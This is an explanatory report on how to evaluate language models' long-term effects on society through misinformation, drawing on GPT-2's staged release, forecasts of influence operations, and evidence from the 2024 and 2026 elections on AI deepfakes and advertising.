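# Evaluating the long-term effects of language models on society: misinformation and its governance

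## What it means to evaluate a model's effect on society

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to requests. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look things up, draft articles and follow the news. Evaluating a model means measuring how it performs or how it affects people and institutions. Most evaluation measures performance, with researchers giving the model a fixed set of questions and scoring its answers. Much less research examines how a model affects society over months and years, and one of the main worries in that research is the spread of false information.

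A model's test scores may not reflect its effect on society. Suppose a chatbot answers programming questions correctly nearly every time, and so does very well on a factuality test, which checks a model's statements against known facts. If programmers like the answers so much that they stop posting questions on public forums, where anyone could read the replies, the stock of public knowledge shrinks even though every user gets good answers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, across places with different levels of access to an AI system. Conversely, a model that repeats popular myths would fail the factuality test but leave public knowledge unchanged if people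 used it only to write comedy sketches and nobody took the sketches for fact.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads to deceive. A false claim can become disinformation as it spreads. For example, a chatbot invents a court ruling, a user believes it and posts it in good faith, and then a campaigner who knows it is false reposts it to deceive others. An evaluator who has only the text cannot tell whether someone posted it to deceive.

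### From a false output to a social effect

Several things have to happen before a false output changes a society. The model produces it, a person sees it and believes it, and someone passes it on. Then enough people keep believing it or acting on it to cause a lasting change in public opinion or some institution.

In May 2023, a fake, AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated widely on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market dropped briefly. So people believed the image, shared it and traded on it. It is harder to tell whether the episode left anyone more doubtful of genuine photographs.

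A test score covers only the start of this chain, and even estimating exposure from it requires knowing how common the tested requests are in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes this estimate for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It takes the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test prompts with a scoring rule. It then multiplies that share by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic text. Although these rates are close, the model let through about twice as large a share of the hateful requests, which were also nearly three times as common. The estimated exposure is roughly 7 queries in 100,000 for hateful text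 and 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. These categories don't include misinformation, but the same calculation would apply to it.

The later links also move when the first one improves. Take some made-up numbers. A chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, its users know it is unreliable, and they believe only 2 of the 10. Its successor gets 4 wrong, but by now the users have stopped checking and believe all 4. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 96% and the number of false beliefs has doubled. (The users also accept many more true answers, so they may well be better informed overall. It depends on how much damage a false belief does compared with the good of a true one, and a factuality score contains no information about that.)

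Some social effects occur outside the chain. The forum example involves no false output. Also, once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss genuine evidence, such as footage of abuse, as fake.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a framework for this gap between output and effect, borrowing the idea from safety engineering. Engineers in older industries judged a process safe by testing each part for failure. That works when the parts interact in a few predictable ways, but it works badly where software and people interact freely, because the interaction itself can cause harm. The framework therefore sorts evaluations by what the evaluator examines. A capability evaluation tests a model's outputs in isolation. A human interaction evaluation tests what happens to people when they use the model. A systemic impact evaluation studies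 effects on institutions, media, politics or the economy that appear only at scale. The boundaries are gradual, and evaluators can work on all three at the same time. The paper's worked example is misinformation.

For misinformation, the obvious capability to measure is factuality. Some researchers automatically check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts. Others use TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives false answers that it learned by imitating human writing. People can also check statements by hand, usually by asking whether a cited source supports each one, although Weidinger and colleagues point out that this ignores the quality of the source. Tests can also go out of date when the facts change, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

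Factuality is also an incomplete guide to whether something will mislead. A synthetic video of a cat scuba diving is false but harmless, because nobody believes it. The paper therefore adds credibility, meaning how real or believable an output seems. Automatic scores measure how closely a generated image resembles real ones, but critics have found that these scores agree poorly with human judgements of quality. Credibility also depends on who is looking and what they already think, which no test of the output alone can capture. The paper suggests societal relevance as a further capability measure, since a fake video of police brutality is likely to do more harm just before an election than at a quiet time. It acknowledges that societal relevance is hard to quantify and that assessing it would need the judgement of fact-checkers and journalists.

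Human interaction evaluation covers deception and persuasion. Researchers show people real and synthetic material and record whether they can tell the two apart, or they measure opinions before and after exposure. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-written falsehoods deceived people more easily than human-written ones did. They also cite evidence that repetition makes a false claim more believable, an effect that a study with only one exposure cannot detect. The implied truth effect matters for policy: when a platform labels some items as fake, people may trust the unlabelled items more, including the false ones. A company that tested only the labelled items would miss this effect.

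At the systemic level, the quantities to measure are public trust in media and the amount of synthetic content in circulation. For these, the paper mostly cites studies of older technology whose methods others could copy. Allen and colleagues, for instance, drew on nationally representative samples of mobile, desktop and television use to estimate how much fake news Americans consume. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found correlational and causal evidence linking digital media use to low political trust. In the misinformation case, only the Stack Overflow comparison measures a social effect of a generative model. The framework makes clear what evidence is needed, but very little of it existed in 2023.

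The paper also gives developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability, companies that build applications for evaluating human interaction, and governments and other outside parties for evaluating systemic impact. This makes some sense, because public bodies have a duty of public safety and can monitor effects for years. But the paper was written by a developer's own researchers, and it assigns the hardest layer to somebody else. It also acknowledges that application companies hold private data on how people use the systems, so outside evaluators may lack the data they need to assess systemic impact.

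### How much of each kind exists

The same team collected every evaluation of a generative AI system's social and ethical risks that it could find up to 10 October 2023 and sorted them by layer. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% evaluated capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a more systematic search by largely the same group, covered more than 200 evaluations published up to 15 December 2023. Again, few of them dealt with people or society. This is partly because outsiders can easily send prompts to a commercial model, and a benchmark needs little more access than that.

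These shares need careful interpretation. ChatGPT was less than a year old in October 2023, so social effects had had little time to appear, and researchers had had even less time to publish on them. The collection also left out studies that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, even if their methods were useful. Finally, the shares count every study equally, although one good national survey could reveal more about public trust than fifty benchmarks.

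Later counts use different categories, and none of them updates the 5.3% directly.

- Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 sources published after release. They found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. But they restricted the study to properties that one can test without knowing how people will use a model, such as bias and energy use, and put effects on people and society out of scope.
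- *Measuring What Matters* (2025) is a count of AI ethics measures. About 57% of them assess the model and 43% its output, against 25% for the interaction between user and output (a measure can fall under more than one heading). Yet 26% concern harms to the social system. Quite a few researchers, it seems, have society in mind while they measure the model.
- Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 68% rely on isolated exchanges of a single turn.
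- Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify papers from ten large conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among 2,182 papers on AI safety, 93.8% use automated metrics, 1.1% study people, 0.8% draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system.

Silva's figures look the starkest, but they are based on a narrow definition of safety centred on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. That scheme puts most work on misinformation under ethics, where 187 of 4,226 papers have misinformation and public discourse as their main subject. Ethics papers study people far more often than safety papers do (10.5%), and audit systems more often too (4.9%). The imbalance is therefore milder for misinformation than the safety figures suggest, though more than two thirds of ethics papers still use automated metrics.

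### Ways to study systemic impact

Weidinger and colleagues list three groups of methods for systemic impact and are candid about the trouble with each.

A developer can release a system in stages, as OpenAI did with its early model GPT-2, or an institution such as a hospital can adopt it as a pilot while researchers observe. A pilot can include an experiment in which some offices use the system and others don't. But the results may not carry over to other places or to full scale. Once everyone adopts a technology, people and markets adjust, and the gain or loss seen in the trial can disappear. Economists call these equilibrium effects. For example, one newsroom might win readers by using AI to write twice as many articles, but if every newsroom does the same, there are no extra readers to win. A pilot also carries some of the risk it is meant to measure, because it requires releasing the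 system to somebody.

Impact assessments can be done before or after deployment. Beforehand, assessors work through guiding questions about what might go wrong. Afterwards, they track indicators such as employment or trust, interview the people affected, and collect incident reports. These later assessments cover real societies over long periods, which pilots rarely do. But their evidence is mostly observational, so it is hard to tell what caused what, and they come too late to prevent the harm they record.

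Forecasts and simulations are available early enough to be useful. Forecasters may start from a model's capabilities or the history of a comparable technology, and researchers can run experiments on simulated populations. The results depend heavily on choices that could reasonably have been different. In the paper's example about labour, a forecaster can estimate how many of a worker's tasks a model could perform, but can't tell from that alone whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job. Similarly, knowing that a model can write a thousand convincing false articles an hour is not enough to predict whether anyone will publish or read them.

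### The timing problem

Methods that can be used early in a model's life give less certain evidence than those that can only be used later. David Collingridge described this general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Before a technology is widely used, it is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

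Weidinger and colleagues think the dilemma is somewhat less severe for software, because a developer can update a model after release. But updates help less with harm that has already spread beyond the model. A company can correct a chatbot's answers about an election in an afternoon, but it cannot bring back a local newspaper that closed because its readers had moved to the chatbot, or withdraw copies of a false claim that are already on other websites.

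They recommend evaluating a model repeatedly, from planning until well after its release. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws similar advice from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, which is to refine the metrics over time and set up institutions to maintain them. But developers who see the same test every month begin to improve the model on that test, and the score stops being a good sign of anything else. Because of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, Weidinger and colleagues want someone other than the developer to hold the tests used for public assurance and keep them secret.

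### What would have happened without the model

The effect of a model on a society is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the model. Nobody can observe the latter, called the counterfactual, even with patience and good data.

Suppose a survey finds that trust in newspapers fell by five points in the two years after chatbots became popular. That fall combines the effect of chatbots with the change that would have happened anyway because of an ugly election, a recession or a trend that began ten years earlier. The survey measures only the total. If trust would have fallen by eight points without chatbots, then chatbots reduced the fall by three points.

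An experimenter gets around this by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or go without it. Because chance made the groups alike, the group without the chatbot stands in for the counterfactual. This works well for measuring effects on individuals, but much less well for effects on a society, because both groups live in the same one. People in the comparison group still read articles that others wrote with chatbots and argue with friends who use them. If the model changes the whole information environment, it affects both groups, and the comparison misses that part of the effect.

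The remaining option is to use places that the technology reached late or not at all as a comparison, as in the Stack Overflow study. In another made-up example, weekly posts fall from 1,000 to 700 where people have easy access to the AI system, and from 1,000 to 900 where they do not. The places with access lost 300 posts, but 100 of those would probably have gone anyway, judging by the places without access, so the estimated effect is a loss of 200. This estimate assumes that both sets of places would otherwise have followed the same path. It is wrong if programmers in the low-access places had other reasons to keep posting, and more data from after the release cannot fully settle whether they did.

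Such comparisons are possible only where access happens to differ and someone has measured the relevant outcome in both places. A sudden policy change can sometimes create a difference in access, though Weidinger and colleagues warn that relying on such changes limits what one can study and requires strong assumptions. Beliefs, unlike forum posts, leave no record to count, and by the time a model is in use nearly everywhere, there may be no low-access place left for comparison. Without a comparison, a fall in public trust is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence against any particular model. Steady trust is equally weak evidence that the model did no harm, since something else may have been raising trust.

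## GPT-2 and the attempt to predict misuse before release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. A user typed an opening and the model continued it, sometimes for a page or more. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts produced reasonable text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI acted on this forecast before the public had used the model.

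### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 comes in four sizes. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and larger versions generally write more coherent text. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its early posts give slightly lower figures for the first three.)

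In February, OpenAI had no such timetable and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported in August that the company had changed its position in May and begun to describe a "staged release", in which it would study each version before releasing the next and give other people time to prepare. OpenAI's own report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes what the company and its research partners studied during the staged release.

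### What they studied between releases

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first test, the model continued a real New York Times article and a person picked the better results. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. A propagandist with staff might pick stories by hand, but a spammer would want text that nobody has to check. So in a follow-up dated October, Kreps and McCain used 300 stories from each of the three larger models, cleaned only by a program. Every story continued from the first sentence of a Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average score out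 of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two highest scores was not statistically significant. Some readers noticed errors and explained them away. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody suspected that a story had no human author.

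OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. The comparison was sensible because anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version, but it depended on OpenAI's earlier releases. The full model scored 0.84 points more than the 355-million-parameter version, and the 774-million-parameter version, public since August, already accounted for about three quarters of that gain. A developer who compares each model only with the last one can make a large total increase through several small ones. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. Everyone in the follow-up read a machine-written story, so there is no score for genuine news to compare with, and Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another instead of randomly assigning people to them.

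Mass-produced fakes would matter less if platforms could recognise them, so OpenAI also built detectors. The best one was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model, in a test where half the passages were machine-written. That is too low for a platform where machine-written posts are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts come from a model. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flags would be mistakes. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and that platforms should also use human judgement and metadata, such as the timing of posts and the network addresses of accounts.

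Detection gets harder after fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a chosen set of texts. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism then fine-tuned the model on four collections of white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. Each resulting model picked up the vocabulary of its source and mostly kept to its ideology, although the white supremacist one briefly called for the destruction of Christianity. Grover, a detector from another group, caught few of these texts but labelled nearly all human writing correctly. The Middlebury team therefore argued that one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be enough to make an account suspicious. That inference holds only if false alarms are much rarer than one in a hundred, which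 their small sample could not establish. The study evaluated the model's capability, so it did not show whether extremists would make such propaganda or whether anyone would believe it.

OpenAI looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation. It sorted possible abusers into amateurs, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and skilled, well-funded groups such as those that governments sponsor. It found people discussing misuse, but no clearly malicious code and no large-scale misuse. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI judged the well-funded groups to be the most likely to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe, so a lack of activity on public forums is weak evidence about them.

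In November OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other organisations had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### The objections, and how they held up

Many researchers thought in February that OpenAI was exaggerating. Anima Anandkumar accused it of using the danger as clickbait, according to a post by the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, which Zeus News reproduced. Lipton thought the company's concern might be genuine and agreed that fabricated text carried some risk. But he considered GPT-2 ordinary progress that tens of other labs could match within a month or two, so he saw no benefit in withholding it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had given journalists access before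 researchers and had published a list of dangers without a rigorous risk assessment. EFF also doubted that any organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The later report supplied much of the missing analysis, but it came out after the headlines about a "robot apocalypse".

Critics also objected that secrecy would damage research. Labs had mostly published their language models in full, which let others check and build on them, and critics feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's example. Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, added that secrecy is the wrong defence against a technology that deceives, because such a technology, unlike a nuclear weapon, does less harm once people know about it. His example was that faked photographs fool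 fewer people once everybody has heard of Photoshop. He therefore wanted the public to see what GPT-2 could do, and would accept at most a short delay with a fixed end date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, replied that the comparison with Photoshop fails, because fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Neither side had measured how quickly people learn to distrust text. Some of those who argued for release were also unsure. The post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching group fast.ai, presents a case for releasing the model without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

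The prediction that others would rebuild the model was the easiest to test, and it came true in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a copy of the full-sized model, made by two master's students with no experience of language modelling (*OpenGPT-2*). They estimated that it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had expected this and claimed only that withholding the model would limit who rebuilt it first and delay others for a while. The delay was about six months. Rebuilding was also harder than some critics implied. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but got a much weaker model, which he decided not to release. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives scores of 8.6 for GPT-2 and 109.5 for his copy on one standard test of word prediction, where lower is better.

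The forecast of misuse is hard to judge because it named no date, scale or severity. A single spam campaign would have confirmed a loose reading of it. A lack of misuse during the nine-month staged release could not have refuted it, because the danger might have been small or the caution might have worked. A better test began in November, when anyone could download the full model. Campaigns traced to GPT-2 that were cheaper or larger than human writers could manage would have supported the forecast. A long search that found none would have counted against it, if the investigators could see what governments and criminal groups were doing.

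Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly with much better models released far later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use he could point to was low-grade text written to make money online, which the list had left out. He thinks he and his colleagues had imagined what an organisation as skilled as their own would do with the model, whereas misuse spread once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let unskilled people join in. (The 2019 report did warn about such interfaces, but left their timing uncertain.) He regrets that OpenAI ran so few experiments to back up the list, and suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to copy it. This is one insider's judgement, without measurements of the harm, but his criticism of the forecast's timing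 and severity is more credible because he had every reason to defend the forecast.

Developers continued to use staged release, but it had problems. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and 12 days later somebody leaked the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The outside studies also depend on the developer's goodwill. Under their agreement with OpenAI, its partners needed written approval from the company before publishing anything, although it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it over an unflattering result.

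### The 2023 forecast of influence operations

The 2019 list described four misuses in a few words each. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) examined one danger in detail, the use of language models in influence operations. These are organised, usually covert attempts to shift opinion in a target population. The team came from OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They used disinformation researcher Camille François's scheme, which divides an operation into its actors, their behaviour and the content they spread.

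Goldstein and colleagues' firmest conclusion, held with high confidence, was that language models would be useful for influence operations. This is a very safe prediction, because it would be true if a model saved even one propagandist an hour's work. The changes they thought possible under each heading are more informative, and we can specify what evidence would bear on them. The table lists their predictions alongside tests added for this report.

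| | Predicted change | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More groups, of more kinds, run operations | New operators appear who could not have afforded writers | The same states and firms still run nearly all operations |
| Actors | Propaganda-for-hire firms become more important | Clients move their money to firms that automate writing | Clients use chatbots themselves and drop the firms |
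| Behaviour | Campaigns grow, and costly tactics get cheaper | Groups produce more per worker after adopting a model | Groups without a model grow just as fast |
| Behaviour | New tactics emerge, such as one-on-one chatbots | Operators use such chatbots in real campaigns | Operators use models only for ordinary posts and translation |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Target audiences believe a group's new posts more than its old ones | They believe both equally |
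| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Investigators miss more planted campaigns when a model writes the text | They catch both kinds equally often, for instance from account data |

Some of this evidence is very hard to get. Investigators often find an operation because its accounts paste the same text repeatedly, but a model can word every post differently. If the last prediction is right, the best-hidden operations are missing from the record, and a low count of known cases may mean that propagandists are hiding successfully. A rising count is just as ambiguous, because companies may be searching harder. The operations that AI companies have since reported (covered in a later section) are therefore only a sample of those that were caught. The next section explains why election results are an even more indirect check.

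Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that they could not foresee several things, including whether propagandists would invest in their own models, whether governments or industries would agree not to use models for propaganda, and when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public. ChatGPT came out about two months before their report and largely settled the last question.

They also set out four stages at which somebody could interrupt an operation, one for each thing that a propagandist needs.

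- The propagandist needs a capable model to exist. Developers could build models that are more sensitive to facts, or plant traceable data that makes a model's output detectable. Governments could restrict data collection or access to AI chips.
- The propagandist needs access to the model. AI companies could tighten their usage rules and agree on norms for releasing models.
- The text has to reach people. Platforms could work with AI companies to identify it, or require proof that a poster is a human being. Publishers could adopt standards that record where content came from.
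- The audience has to believe it. Schools and other institutions could teach media literacy, and developers could offer tools that help readers judge what they see.

Goldstein and colleagues did not endorse any of these measures and expected no single one to be enough. Some would need technical breakthroughs, and some might do more harm than good. The staged release of GPT-2 applied only at the second stage, and it stopped working once the full model was public. Dividing the measures by stage also helps evaluators choose what to measure. An access rule succeeds if propagandists give up or have to use a worse model, and fails if they can easily switch to an equally good one. A media literacy campaign could succeed without reducing the number of fake posts, if fewer people believed them.

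### Researchers' forecasts about their own papers

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked for this kind of foresight in every submitted paper by requiring a statement of the paper's broader impact. The requirement resembled an earlier proposal by Hecht and colleagues, but the organisers' exact aims were unclear. They replaced the statement with a checklist the following year.

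The published studies mostly describe what the researchers wrote. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements. These covered benefits and harms in areas such as privacy, labour and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce the harm. They varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collects all 1,898 statements and compares how much authors engaged with the task, and whether they wrote about good or bad effects, across subject areas, countries and types of employer. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020) asked researchers what they thought of the requirement. None of these studies was designed to check whether the predictions came true, and in 2020 and 2021 it was too early to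 do so.

Many of the statements may never be testable, because a claim like "This method could be misused to spread misinformation" is compatible with anything that happens later. A testable prediction needs at least a kind of user, a use and a date, for example that within three years sellers will use the method to write fake product reviews. The authors also had little reason to be that specific, since they were describing the dangers of work they wanted to publish.

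The vaguer statements could still be useful as a group. Researchers could compare papers whose authors warned of misuse with papers of similar subject and influence whose authors did not, counting the documented misuses of each. If the papers with warnings had clearly more, their authors knew something about where harm would come from, even if they could not say when or how much. If the counts were the same, the warnings would do little to help decide which work to hold back.

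## Election forecasts checked against the 2024 and 2026 elections

Election forecasts are easier to check than OpenAI's list of misuses because an election has a date. The US presidential election of November 2024 was the first since AI tools for making text, images and voices became widely available, and many other countries also voted that year. The US midterms of November 2026 were a second test, with better tools and far more AI-made advertising.

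### The forecasts for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk. It warned that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". The ranking came from a survey of expert opinion and put no probability on any particular harm. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan check this forecast against the year's elections.

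Other forecasters warned of particular dangers, which Tuquero (2024) reviewed after the vote in *‘Not the AI election’*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Experts had warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did) might mislead voters or keep them at home. Researchers had also warned in 2023 that AI could make foreign influence operations faster and cheaper. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes further warnings about fabricated evidence of election fraud. Most of these forecasters wrote about what AI "could" do, so an election with little AI deception would not strictly refute them, but their readers had good reason to expect a lot of it.

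Kapoor and Narayanan had forecast the opposite in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a language model that people could run on their own computers. They wrote that the release would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation. They argued that generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but that the hard part for a propagandist is still getting people to see it.

An early incident seemed to support the warnings. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. A street magician hired by a political consultant said the recording took him 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. The Federal Communications Commission soon banned AI-generated voices in automated calls and later fined the consultant $6 million. According to Tuquero, the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

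### Counting the known cases

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's AI Elections Project, which recorded known uses of AI to make political content during elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether someone meant to deceive in each case. For each deceptive case, they estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. The most common use among these was campaigning, with some candidates openly using AI to translate speeches into languages they did not speak. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. However, Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the cases by intent, so a chatbot that gave a voter wrong information counted as non-deceptive. The 39 cases therefore include some misinformation but no disinformation.

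They also found that the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor for no more than a few hundred dollars. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden call. Donald Trump shared AI images of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, but his supporters could have staged similar photographs by handing out free shirts at a rally. Two of the images he shared were real. One video in WIRED's list turned out to show a hired actor and involve no AI.

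The third finding is more an argument than a measurement. Kapoor and Narayanan think that demand for misinformation explains more than supply does. People look for claims that fit their worldview and are less sceptical of them, so a false claim mostly reaches partisans who already agree with it, and any extra falsehoods compete for the same people's attention. This would explain why people fall for cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, often by crude editing. In India, for example, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

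Other counts from 2024 also found that AI played a small part.

- The News Literacy Project, a US education group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in the election misinformation it documented. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.
- Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated.
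- Researchers at Purdue University built a database of political deepfakes. Satire was the most common purpose, followed by harming somebody's reputation and then entertainment.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted only items that had gone viral. It found 16 in the UK general election of July 2024 and 11 in that summer's European Union and French elections combined. It saw no clear sign that they had changed a result, but it did find voters who had become unsure whether genuine material was real.

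### Was the fear overblown?

The most dramatic forecasts were wrong about 2024, since a wave of deepfakes big enough to destabilise a country would have been hard to miss. Daniel Schiff, who helped build the Purdue database, told Tuquero that no massive last-minute campaign had misled voters about polling places. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the final weeks were that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief. AI did not drive the spread of either, although people did illustrate the first with AI images. In Governing's *Concerns About AI Election Impacts Are Overblown (So Far)*, Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also found no evidence that deepfakes had meaningfully affected the results. But none of these reviews could have detected a moderate effect.

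The lists contain only cases that somebody noticed and identified as AI. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised to find so few, and they acknowledge that many may be missing. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023. The lists are least informative about language models, because a paragraph written by one and posted from an ordinary account looks like any other post, while a fake video of a president attracts fact-checkers.

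The cost estimates have a different limitation, because Kapoor and Narayanan priced the items that people actually made in 2024, one at a time. That method cannot detect a new kind of campaign that becomes affordable only when each item is nearly free, which is one of the changes that Goldstein and colleagues thought possible in 2023. A campaign making a single fake would hardly care whether it paid $1 with AI or $300 without it. But 10,000 versions, each written for a different small group of voters, would cost $10,000 with AI and $3 million without it.

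Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that 10,000 fakes without an audience do no more harm than one. This reply is strong and fits the 2024 evidence. Trump spread false claims about immigrants voting illegally through speeches, interviews and his own social media accounts, without needing AI. But the argument applies better to posts than to chatbots, which already have an audience because people come to them with questions. Kapoor and Narayanan also limit their claim about demand, which they think applies best to close, polarised contests where the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

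Precautions may also have limited the harm. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Schiff believes that bans, deepfake detection and public awareness all mattered. If he is right, the forecasts helped prevent the harm they described. But PolitiFact found that Meta's image generator easily made pictures that could support the story about pets.

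None of these reviews compared the votes people cast with the votes they would have cast without AI content. There are two possible comparisons, and they can give very different answers. In a made-up example, an AI attack ad costs a candidate 2 points compared with no ad at all. The ordinary attack ad that the campaign would otherwise have run would have cost the candidate 1.8 points. The ad's effect is then 2 points, but AI accounts for only 0.2 of them. To measure both, researchers could randomly assign districts to the AI ad, the ordinary ad or no ad, and compare the results. (Persuasion experiments, covered in a later section, measure changes in opinion and not election results.)

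The tools of 2024 were also weaker than those of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that better tools would matter much, because such tools would not change the demand for misinformation.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track US political advertising, counted ads that campaigns and other groups had generated or enhanced with AI. It put spending on these ads at $50,000 for the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). For the 2026 cycle, it had found 33 ads by May 2026, with about $20 million spent on them. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) raised the count to 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood,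 2026) reported that the count had reached 220 ads by mid-October. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final total more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

The project finds these ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and having staff look for AI visuals. It also uses data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks advertising. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz explained that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses, so the true totals are higher. The growth rate is less certain than the 2026 total because the 2024 figure is so small. If the project had missed $1 million of AI advertising in 2024, spending would still have grown enormously, but less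 than 200-fold.

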